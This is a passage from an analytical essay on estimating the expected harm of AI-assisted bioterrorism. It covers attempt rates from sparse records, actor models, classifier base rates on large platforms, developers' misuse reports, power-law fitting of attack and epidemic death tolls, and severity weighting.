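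After zero events, the observed rate is too low for calculating expected harm because it would make the expected harm zero, and the upper limit of 3/n is too high because it is deliberately pessimistic. One standard compromise adds half an event to the count before dividing by n, which gives 0.11 per million in the example with biologists.

Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a model has increased the number of attempts. Suppose the true rate is two attempts in 30 years and a new technology doubles it. The next 30 years would then bring four attempts on average, but four or more would occur 14% of the time even at the old rate. An analyst who accepted at most a 5% risk of a false alarm would have to wait for a sixth attempt. At the doubled rate, the chance of seeing six or more within 30 years is only about one in five.

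### Unrecorded attempts, waves and easier success

The public record undercounts people who intend mass harm, because American authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots that state or local police stop, and a person who gives up leaves no trace. Righetti's best evidence on the size of the undercount concerns ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. The public record contains about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it, over thirty times the recorded rate.

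If the same factor applied to epidemic weapons, the rate of two events in 600 million person-years would rise to 0.1 per million, and Righetti's figure of 0.03 would look moderate. But the factor rests on the impressions of a few specialists, and ricin may attract more casual attempts because it is easier to make than a virus. The factor therefore shows only that a ninefold gap is possible.

Attempts may also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people inspired by a group but not connected to it carried out half of them. Media coverage can encourage imitation, as some studies have found for suicides and public shootings. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

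The Poisson interval is too narrow when attempts come in waves, because two attempts prompted by the same event are closer to one observation than two. After a single observed attempt, the 95% interval for the expected number of attempts runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a ratio of about 220. Even an accurate long-run average could be a poor guide to the years just after a release.

A release may change the attempt rate. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. His scenario with substantial AI help doubles the attempt rates of graduates and others but leaves the rate for biologists unchanged. The doubling is an assumption, but an increase is plausible. If a model makes success ten times as likely and doubles the number of attempts, successful attacks become twenty times as frequent,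 which is twice the estimate an analyst would get by holding the attempt rate fixed.

How far the rate could rise depends on why bioterrorism has been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity mostly to technical limits and takes the view that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Aum Shinrikyo fits this explanation, since it turned to sarin after its biological efforts failed.

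The alternative is that hardly anyone wants an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb can attract it with less effort. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. But people acting alone may have fewer such loyalties, and a few ideologies welcome the death of most of humanity.

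Mass shootings are partial evidence of how many people would attempt mass harm if it were easy. They require little skill, so technical difficulty does not explain their rarity. In the United States, about one adult in 66 million carries out a public mass shooting each year. This suggests that a lack of willing people would keep biological attacks rare even if the biology became easy. But at the same rate, a population of 20 million graduates would still produce an attempt about every three years.

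### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The danger from a given number of attempts depends on who makes them. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) examined whether the main threat comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot. In their model, an actor must complete a chain of N independent steps. Actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for weak actors to close to one for strong ones.

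A simplified version has two kinds of actor. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, a hundred strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 | 99% |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 6 | 1 | 53 | 2% |
| 8 | 0.01 | 43 | 0.02% |

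Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern. If an attack occurs, the perpetrator is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are much more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. Helping them at each step has a similar effect. In the six-step case, raising weak actors' chance of success at each step from 10% to 30% increases their successful attacks from 1 to 729, and their share of all successful attacks from 2% to 93%.

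The model in *Who Should We Fear More* also shows that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success. If an actor has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the sixth, making the first five certain raises the overall chance 32-fold, but only to 1 in 10,000.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that such a step exists. He believes that finding out how a novel agent would behave outside the laboratory is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and that only well-resourced actors could do it. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says believe that weak actors make up most of the danger. However, their model supports that view only when the steps are few or easy. Montague's argument also concerns novel agents, whereas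 Righetti's baseline estimate assumes a known virus.

A rate per million people is of little use for strong actors. Whether a government starts a weapons programme depends on its leaders and its strategic situation, and neither can be inferred from statistics on shootings or extremist beliefs. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on the lone virus terrorist and neglect states and organised groups. An estimate like Righetti's leaves those actors out, so it covers only part of the expected harm from biological attacks.

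### Capability tests and observed use

Developers have much more evidence about their models than about the people who might misuse them. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the assessment of malicious use into three stages, whose initials form the name:

- **Plausibility** is whether a system can serve a particular malicious purpose at all. Testers who play the part of an attacker, known as red teams, try to make it do so at least once.
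- **Performance** is how well and how cheaply it does so compared with other methods, which researchers measure with benchmarks and experiments.
- **Observed use** is whether people actually use it for that purpose. The evidence comes from platform monitoring, journalism and databases of incidents.

A developer can run the plausibility and performance tests before release, but these tests don't measure how many people would attempt mass harm. Performance gives an indirect clue, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works better than what they have. Observed use is direct evidence, but it comes only after release, so a developer deciding whether to release a new model must rely on records of how people used earlier, weaker models. Goldstein and Sastry also warn of selection effects, because malicious users try to hide. The users a platform catches may be less careful than those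 it misses.

### From a population to a platform

Suppose that a model has N users and that each has a probability p of attempting mass harm in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very close to exp(−Np). Therefore

> chance of at least one attempt = 1 − exp(−Np)

With a billion users and a rate of 0.03 per million, Np is 30 and at least one attempt is practically certain. At the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million, Np is 1 and the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. With only a million users and a rate of 0.03 per million, that chance is 3%. So there is rarely any doubt that someone on a very large platform will try. Expected harm depends on Np, which keeps growing after the chance of at least one attempt has levelled off near 100%.

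This calculation assumes that users resemble the population from which the rate was estimated. Applying a rate for science graduates to a billion users of all kinds probably overstates how many would attempt mass harm. However, a model known to be useful for attacks could attract a disproportionate number of attackers, which would make the estimate too low.

A developer might try to find the 30 would-be attackers with a classifier, a program that flags suspicious users. Suppose it flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of innocent users. It would then flag 27 of the 30 attackers and a million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 37,000 would be an attacker. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about 83 years of full-time labour.

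Even a better classifier that wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms, or 370 for each attacker. For half of the flagged users to be attackers, it could wrongly flag only 27 people in a billion. A second, independent check with the original error rates would leave 24 attackers and 1,000 innocent users flagged. In practice the checks would not be independent, because a virologist's questions that trigger one system will often trigger another.

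How the developer responds to a flag therefore matters a lot. Refusing to answer a dangerous question slightly inconveniences a million people and could still deny help to most of the attackers, but reporting a million people to the police would be indefensible. The 90% figure is also hard to verify. There are 30 real attackers a year and most are never identified, so the developer has to measure the catch rate on simulated attacks.

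### What developers' misuse counts can show

Developers now publish figures on misuse, though these may not directly measure the attempt rate. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. The company reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half.

These counts can't be converted into rates. When Anthropic introduced the reports, it listed banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, reports to a child-protection organisation and government requests for data, but not the number of active users. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the doubling during 2025 came from more misuse, more users or better detection.

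The numerator is also unsuitable. It counts accounts, and one person can open several. It includes bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported regions as well as for harmful use, and the totals don't show how many bans, if any, were related to mass harm. The share of mistaken bans is also unknown. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, but most banned users did not appeal.

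OpenAI mostly publishes case studies. It reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks behind scams, covert influence operations and malicious cyber activity. It also observes that attackers mostly add AI to existing methods to work faster. A network can have any number of members, and OpenAI chooses which cases to describe. The case studies are useful evidence about common misuse, but they don't give a rate of attempts at mass harm.

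Any one company also sees only part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that attackers seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Adding up different companies' counts would therefore count some attackers twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp, so OpenAI's own monitoring may not have found the operation first.

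Such leads could help estimate how much misuse a company misses. Suppose its monitoring finds 40 operations, outside partners independently report 20, and 8 are on both lists. The monitoring caught 8 of the partners' 20, or 40%, which suggests there are about 100 operations in total. To turn this into a rate, the company would also need to publish its number of active users and separate its cases by type of harm. This could work quite well for scams. For attempts at mass harm, both lists might well be empty, and the upper limit of 3/n would then apply only if the monitoring reliably caught every attempt.

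## What past attacks and epidemics say about severity

Expected harm depends on how many people successful attacks kill, as well as on how often attacks are attempted. When the tail is heavy, the mean death toll depends on the tail exponent and the ceiling. Researchers can estimate the exponent from thousands of terrorist attacks, far fewer wars and large epidemics, and very few deadly biological attacks. But the events with the best records are the least similar to an engineered epidemic.

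### How to fit a tail

The analyst starts by choosing a lower cut-off, m, and ignores every event below it, because small events often follow a different pattern from large ones. Small events distort the exponent if the cut-off is too low, and too few events remain if it is too high. Clauset and Woodard choose the cut-off that makes the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data as small as possible.

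For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ above the cut-off, the exponent that makes the record most probable is

> α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

This is essentially the Hill estimator. For a cut-off of 10 deaths and five invented attacks that killed 12, 15, 20, 40 and 200 people, the natural logarithms of each death toll divided by the cut-off add up to 5.7, so α is 5/5.7, or 0.88. If the largest attack had killed 2,000 people instead, α would be 0.63. The standard error is about α/√n, which is 0.4 for the original five events and would be 0.04 for 500 events with the same α. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) warns that drawing a straight line through the data on a graph with logarithmic scales, though easier, gives biased estimates.

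The generalized Pareto distribution is a more flexible alternative. It describes the amount y by which an event exceeds a high threshold:

> P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the weight of the tail. When ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and when ξ is negative, no event can exceed a fixed maximum. Mathematicians have proved that for most common distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach this form, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a power law. But a short record can easily produce a negative estimate of ξ by chance, and the analyst would then conclude that catastrophes above the estimated maximum are impossible.

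After estimating the exponent, the analyst fits other distributions to the same events and compares how probable the data are under each. If chance could explain the differences, several distributions remain plausible. To measure uncertainty, the analyst draws a new record of the same length from the original events, allowing repeats, and fits the tail again. Repeating this thousands of times, a method called bootstrapping, gives a range of exponents and probabilities. Clauset and Woodard tested their version on artificial data with a known tail. With about 100 events or more, the estimated probability was off by only a few per cent on average.

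Readers also have to check which exponent a paper reports. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* and Clauset's papers on terrorism use the density exponent, which is one higher than the tail exponent, so the 2.4 that Clauset and Woodard report corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.4. At 1.4, about one in 2,600 attacks with at least 10 deaths would kill 2,749 people or more. Someone who mistook 2.4 for the tail exponent would calculate one in 715,000.

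### The tail of terrorism

Clauset and colleagues estimated a tail exponent of 1.38 for deaths, with a standard error of 0.06, using only the 547 of their 9,101 deadly attacks that killed at least 12 people. The exponent was 1.46 for injuries and 1.48 for deaths and injuries together. The power law persisted despite large changes in international politics, and it held for different types of weapon and for rich and poor target countries. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) finds the same pattern for deaths per attack within individual cities, using a different database.

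With an exponent of 1.4, the largest attacks contribute substantially to expected deaths but do not dominate them. Attacks that kill at least 10 people, the cut-off, would kill 35 on average. Attacks at least as deadly as the one on New York would account for 11% of the deaths, and attacks that killed more than a million people for 1%. If biological attacks had the same tail, a developer could estimate most of the expected harm without considering the worst catastrophes.

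But a single exponent for all terrorism hides large differences between types of attack. Clauset and Woodard found that international attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, have an exponent of about 0.93, low enough for the mean to depend on the ceiling. These make up 12% of the attacks. Attacks with unconventional weapons also have a heavier tail than those with guns, knives or explosives.

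The exponents for all attacks and for international attacks can't both hold at every size. Clauset and Woodard estimate a 30% chance that at least one attack as large as the one on New York would have occurred worldwide between 1968 and 2007, but 47.5% when they use only international attacks. The chance for all attacks can't be lower than the chance for international attacks, because the full database includes them. The fitted curves are approximations over the range of the data, and they already disagree at the largest event observed.

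### The chance of another 9/11

To estimate that 30%, Clauset and Woodard first removed the attack on New York from the data so that it could not raise the estimate of its own probability. The deadliest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people. They then fitted a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential, whose exceedance probability falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. None fitted significantly better than the others. (In 2007, Clauset and colleagues had rejected the lognormal.)

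Clauset and Woodard put the attack back into the data and forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021 for three possible numbers of deadly attacks per year. The table shows the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths in that decade.

| Tail model | 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Power law, cut-off fixed at 10 | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
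| Power law, cut-off estimated each time | 35% (18–67%) | – | – | – |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The historical estimates differ by a factor of three. That is fairly good agreement, but 2,749 deaths is only about five and a half times the toll in Sinjar, and the curves diverge at higher death tolls. A separate calculation that fits each weapon type individually gives an estimate of 56%, with an interval from 34% to 84%.

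Clauset's blog post *What is the probability of a 9/11-size terrorist attack?* (2011) shows how much the estimated probability depends on the method. A report for the US Department of Defense had applied a power law to attacks of every size and estimated a 23% chance of an attack that large between 1968 and 2006. But its model predicted that 4.2% of attacks would kill at least 10 people, and the actual share was 7.6%. So Clauset applied the power law only to attacks with more than 10 deaths, which raised the estimate to 32.6%. Allowing for uncertainty about the exponent raised it to 40.3%. He expected the estimate to fall again if he included two other distributions, the lognormal and the stretched exponential.

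The starting figure of 23% may be too high. The post lists a density exponent of 2.38 and 9,101 attacks as its inputs. With those inputs, a power law that starts at one death gives each attack a chance of about 0.000018 of killing at least 2,749 people, not the 0.000028 in the post. The chance of at least one such attack among the 9,101 is then 15%.

An earlier forecast by Clauset and Maxwell Young was much more alarming. Dumé (2005), in *Global terrorism follows a power law*, quotes them as expecting another attack at least as severe as 11 September within seven years if the pattern and frequency of attacks did not change. No such attack occurred in that time. This alone is weak evidence against the forecast, because if such attacks occur every seven years on average, about 37% of seven-year periods will have none.

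The tail exponent is a better reason to doubt the seven-year estimate. Clauset and Young's data, which counted deaths and injuries together, contained 7,088 attacks with casualties over 37 years, or about 190 a year. If the attack on New York caused roughly 5,000 casualties, one attack of that size every seven years requires an exponent of about 0.85. In 2007, Clauset and colleagues fitted only attacks with at least 47 casualties and reported an exponent of 1.48, which implies an attack with 5,000 casualties about once in 80 years.

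The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 are also hard to test. No attack in that decade killed as many as 2,749 people. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of this outcome was 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal. The result therefore favours the lognormal by a factor of only 1.5.

### Wars and epidemics

Wars have a heavier tail than terrorist attacks. A chapter on violent conflict in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates a tail exponent between 0.4 and 0.7, after rescaling casualties to account for a limit on how many people a war can kill. Historians' estimates of war deaths vary widely, so the analysis draws a number between the low and high estimates for each war, applies the Hill estimator, and repeats this 100,000 times. The chapter also finds that the average of the recorded wars probably underestimates the true mean by a factor of at least three,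 as expected with a heavy tail.

Epidemics are a closer reference class for an engineered disease, but the shape of their tail is less certain. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) claimed that deaths in major epidemics are "strongly fat-tailed". Corral re-examined that claim the same year in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found that a power law may fit, but that distributions without a fat tail could explain the data equally well. Physicists have theoretical reasons to expect a power law, but Corral does not think the available data can confirm it.

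The tail also depends on whether deaths are counted in absolute numbers or as a share of the population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the death toll of the sixth-century plague of Justinian at 25 million, more than 10% of the world's population. The same share of today's population would be over 800 million. The influenza of 1918 killed more than 50 million, more than twice as many as the plague, but a far smaller share of the population. Neither unit is obviously right for predicting a modern epidemic, because today's population has more people to infect but also has modern medicine.

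Even so, the record of epidemics is more informative about the worst outcomes than the record of attacks, because its largest events are closer to the maximum possible death toll. An epidemic that killed all 8 billion people would be 160 times as deadly as the influenza of 1918. Epidemics that large would be 13 times rarer than epidemics above 50 million deaths if α were 0.5, and 160 times rarer if α were 1. An attack that killed 8 billion people would be almost 3 million times as deadly as the attack on New York, the largest in the record. Estimates of how much rarer such an attack would be differ by a factor of 1,700 between the same two exponents.

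### The part of Righetti's estimate above 10 million deaths

Righetti estimates 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. If the uncertainty is lognormal, this interval implies a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million, so his estimate looks like a mean. But the interval leaves a 5% chance of more than 10 million deaths, and the mean depends on how that 5% is distributed.

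The next table keeps the lognormal up to 10 million deaths and replaces the part above that with different power laws, capped at 8 billion deaths. All four distributions have the same median and 90% interval.

| Tail above 10 million deaths | Mean deaths per epidemic | Share from epidemics above 100 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lognormal | 2.7 million | 3% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 3.1 million | 14% |
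| Power law, α = 1 | 5.4 million | 50% |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 29 million | 91% |

Epidemics above 100 million deaths contribute little to the mean with a lognormal tail, but they make up nine-tenths of it at α = 0.5. An expert's median and 90% interval are therefore not enough to tell which of these means is right. For a heavy-tailed harm, it would help to ask experts separately for the chance of more than 100 million deaths, which in this example is 0.05% with the lognormal tail and 1.6% at α = 0.5.

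### Extrapolating to five billion deaths

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate much further to estimate the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. They take an exponent of about 0.5 from earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. If every attack kills at least one person, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion is

> (5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

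They assume one attack a year, and that 10% of attacks this deadly would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society breaks down. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for biological warfare, with an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years, gives 0.5 in a million.

The answer depends almost entirely on the exponent:

| α | Chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion |
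|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 660,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1.4 | 1 in 38 trillion |

An error of 0.1 in the exponent α changes the result about ninefold. If α is 0.5, its standard error falls to 0.1 only after 25 deadly attacks, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's sources contain far fewer deadly biological attacks than that. The sources list 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, causing five deaths. They also list 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death in total.

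The rate of one attack a year is too high for the formula, which applies to attacks that kill at least one person. That rate also counts hoaxes, threats and attacks without casualties. Only about two of the incidents killed anyone, or one every 22 years. At that rate, the annual extinction risk from terrorism falls from 1.4 in a million to about 0.06 in a million.

The same records are hard to reconcile with the original assumptions. If one deadly attack had occurred each year with α = 0.5, a tenth of them, or about four since 1972, would have killed more than 100 people. The chance of seeing none would be about 1%. The exponent also mixes injuries with deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum Shinrikyo, whose victims mostly survived, as an example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties, but they then use the exponent to predict deaths.

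Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their calculation a naive extrapolation and compare it with two other methods. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%. An estimate based on laboratory research on dangerous pathogens gave between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million per year, but it assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic threatens humanity's existence, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary. They consider the numbers useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. They also argue that the uncertainty is no cause for reassurance, which seems right, because if an estimate is very low, most of the ways it could be badly wrong would mean a higher risk.

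### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) concludes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie provide little credible support even for their low estimates. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, puts the chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 at 1 in 30. That is more than 200 times the risk of about 1 in 7,000 per century that Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate for terrorism. Thorstad argues that even someone who accepts the power law has no reason to accept Ord's figure.

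Thorstad's other objections rely on evidence that power laws leave out. Past pandemics killed a large share of the population in some regions, but civilisation recovered. The only mammal known to have died out from disease is a species of rat on a remote island. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons and, according to an expert he quotes, never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He also cites researchers who expect a bioterrorist to use a poorly suited pathogen and crude methods, and to cause far fewer casualties than in the usual mass-casualty scenarios. Given this evidence, he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who claim a high risk.

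Readers of the essay disputed several of these points. Steven Byrnes replied that the science of 2085 may allow things that were impossible in 1985 or 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about it yet. Vasco Grilo, who mostly sided with Thorstad, answered that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too, so the net effect isn't obvious. Another commenter had argued that a bioterrorist would need a large and sophisticated delivery system to cause more than a regional incident, but Jeff Kaufman pointed out that this doesn't account for contagion.

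One commenter also criticised Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical, objecting that it rested on a handful of researchers. The commenter cited a forecasting tournament in which specialists raised their median estimate of this extinction risk from 0.7% to 1%. Superforecasters there lowered theirs from 0.1% to 0.01%. The specialists may not be representative, since 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common.

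The historical record gives little support for a high risk of extinction, as Thorstad argues, but it doesn't establish that the risk is low, and he offers no estimate of his own. His objections also apply less to expected deaths than to extinction. He notes that a US government report on dangerous laboratory research modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk. An epidemic that killed 80 million people would still be about 30 times as deadly as the average in Righetti's estimate, and a developer would have to account for it even if extinction were impossible.

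### Whether small attacks and engineered epidemics share a mechanism

A power law fitted to small attacks can predict large ones only if the same process produces both. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* models one possible process for armed conflict, in which fighters form groups that later break up. The severity of an event depends on the size of the group, and the resulting severities approximately follow a power law. This could explain why bombings and battles of very different sizes lie on one curve. The model does not apply to a contagious disease, which can kill many people even if a single person released it.

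The size of an outbreak depends on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases for each initial case, or 10 cases at R = 0.9. If R is exactly 1, the total number of cases follows a power law with α = 0.5. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the same exponent, but the agreement looks accidental, because neither sarin nor anthrax spreads from person to person as this model requires.

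If R is above 1, the outbreak either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until immunity or countermeasures stop it. In the simplest model, without countermeasures, the share of the population that becomes infected, z, satisfies

> 1 − z = e^(−Rz)

At R = 1.5 the share of the population infected is 58%, and at R = 2 it is 80%. Outbreaks are then either very small or very large, with few in between, so a straight line fitted to the small ones would not predict the large ones. Many attacks could therefore fail before a catastrophe, with no medium-sized attack as a warning. Righetti's model accounts for this by assigning a 20% chance that a release grows into an epidemic and estimating deaths only for the releases that do.

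Natural epidemics share this mechanism, so they are the better reference class for severity once an engineered disease is spreading. They are still an imperfect guide, because an attacker could choose a pathogen for its potential to spread, while governments might respond more forcefully to a deliberate release. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also note that a pathogen's deadliness often trades off against its ability to spread, so evolution may limit how deadly natural diseases become. An engineered pathogen might not face the same limit.

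### What AI could change

AI might make attacks more frequent without changing the distribution of their severity. Righetti assumes this in his scenario in which AI helps with laboratory work and planning. Expected deaths rise sevenfold because more people try and more of them succeed in the laboratory, while the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths per epidemic stay the same.

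AI could also lower the exponent. Suppose that for each tenfold increase in deaths, an attacker has to overcome one more obstacle, with the same chance s each time. The chance of killing at least 10^k people is then s^k, which is a power law with

> α = −log₁₀(s)

A 4% chance of passing each obstacle gives α = 1.4, and a 32% chance gives α = 0.5. If a model doubles this chance, s, then α falls by 0.3, whatever its original value. Attacks with at least 10 deaths become twice as likely, those with at least a million deaths become 64 times as likely, and those with at least a billion become 512 times as likely. A developer who measured the uplift on small attacks and applied it to attacks of all sizes would greatly underestimate the increase in expected harm. Real obstacles are not so evenly spaced, and help with one might shift only part of the curve.

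The maximum death toll could rise if AI helped someone create a disease that spreads further or kills more of the infected than any natural one. Righetti considers a scenario in which AI also helps to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, by discovering new ones or spreading existing sensitive information. In that scenario, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. But countermeasures developed with AI could reduce the size of the largest epidemics.

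Existing records can't show which of these changes is most likely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no real AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet. The history of terrorism gives some reason to expect a stable exponent, since the power law held through four decades of technological change. But almost all attackers in those decades used guns and bombs. Unconventional weapons have a heavier tail, so AI could make terrorism as a whole more heavy-tailed by leading more attackers to use them, even if the exponent for each type of weapon stayed the same.

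## Severity weights and what they hide

To add up fraud, power cuts and epidemics, an analyst needs to convert each harm into a common unit using a severity weight. When the tail is heavy, the weights also determine how much of the tail the total includes.

The simplest way to measure severity is to count deaths. This requires few judgements, but it gives injuries, financial losses and every other harm a weight of zero. Most analysts who want to include those harms either put a price on deaths or sort all harms into ranked levels.

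### Pricing deaths

The value of a statistical life is the amount that a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use about $10 million when they set safety rules (Jones, 2025, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*). *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million, to forecasts of global catastrophes.

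In Righetti's scenario with substantial AI help, there are 12,000 additional deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. (At $8.75 million per death, the total is $105 billion.) He concludes that such a model would meet the $100 billion threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But at $8 million per death the total is $96 billion, just below the threshold, and at $11.8 million it is $142 billion. The estimate of deaths matters more than the value assigned to each one. Righetti's eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 2,000 deaths a year without the AI help and 8,000 with it, and the difference of 6,000 deaths is below the threshold at any of these values per death.

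Pricing deaths also allows a comparison with ordinary crime. Anterola and colleagues' illustrative figure of $68 billion a year for cyberattacks equals about 7,800 deaths at $8.75 million each. That is fewer than Righetti's 12,000, but it would be more if a death were priced below $5.7 million. The comparison is rough because the two estimates concern different models.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and it stops making sense for large ones. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's output per person. At that rate, avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which the average American could not pay. This is less of a problem for rare catastrophes, because each person's own risk stays small. Spread over 8 billion people, 12,000 deaths a year is a risk of 1.5 in a million each, worth $15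 a year at $10 million per life. But people in poor countries could not pay as much as Americans. An analyst who uses the American figure for everyone treats all deaths equally, but the result no longer represents what people would pay.

### Averaging ordinal scores

An ordinal scale sorts harms into ranked levels, for example from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. The numbers only give an order. Level 4 is worse than level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so averaging the numbers causes problems.

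Suppose levels 1 to 5 stand for 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths. Risk A always causes harm at level 3. Risk B has a 99% chance of level 1 and a 1% chance of level 5. B's expected deaths are about 1 million and A's are 10,000, but A looks much worse if we average the levels, because its average is 3 and B's is 1.04. B would need a 50% chance of level 5 to match A's average level, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance to match A's expected deaths.

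This happens because each level is a hundred times worse than the one below, which makes the score a logarithm of the death toll. Ranking risks by average score is therefore the same as ranking them by the geometric mean of their death tolls, which is 1.2 for B. For a lognormal distribution, the geometric mean equals the median, so the average score ranks such risks by median harm. Power laws give a similar result. If the smallest event kills one person and scores can be fractional, the average score for a tail exponent α is about 1 + 0.22/α. With deaths capped at 5 billion, lowering α from 1.1 to 0.5 raises the mean death toll from 9.9 to 141,000, but the average score rises only from 1.20 to 1.43.

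Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, defend ordinal scales because precise severity numbers are often arbitrary. They point out that curators of an AI incident database often rate the same incident differently. They argue that ranking harms without assuming any distance between the levels makes the results less sensitive to these disagreements. This is a good argument for using ordinal scales to sort past incidents, but it doesn't help with expected harm, because an order alone cannot determine whether a 1% chance of level 5 is worse than the certainty of level 3. An analyst has to assume distances to compare the two, and averaging the level numbers assumes that the distances are all equal.

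Some scales combine severity and likelihood in a single grade. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), researchers used a reasoning model to grade the harmfulness of another model's answers on four levels, from "negligible" to "high". An answer is "negligible" if the worst-case severity is low or the likelihood is extremely low, and "high" if the worst-case severity is high or a moderate or severe harm is likely. An extremely unlikely catastrophe therefore meets both definitions, and its grade depends on how the grader resolves the conflict.

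Other metrics cap the score. *FUSE* (2026) rates dangerous answers on four components, such as completeness and ease of carrying out the instructions, with at most 25 points each. The worst possible answer therefore counts only twice as much as one with 50 points, whatever the difference in potential deaths. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harms, measures tail risk by reporting the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes alongside the overall average. But this doesn't help if the scores have already compressed the tail. In the example above, the worst 5% of outcomes for risk B have an average score of 1.8, still below A's 3. Measured in deaths, the same average is 20 million for B and 10,000 for A.

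### The Delphi study's five levels

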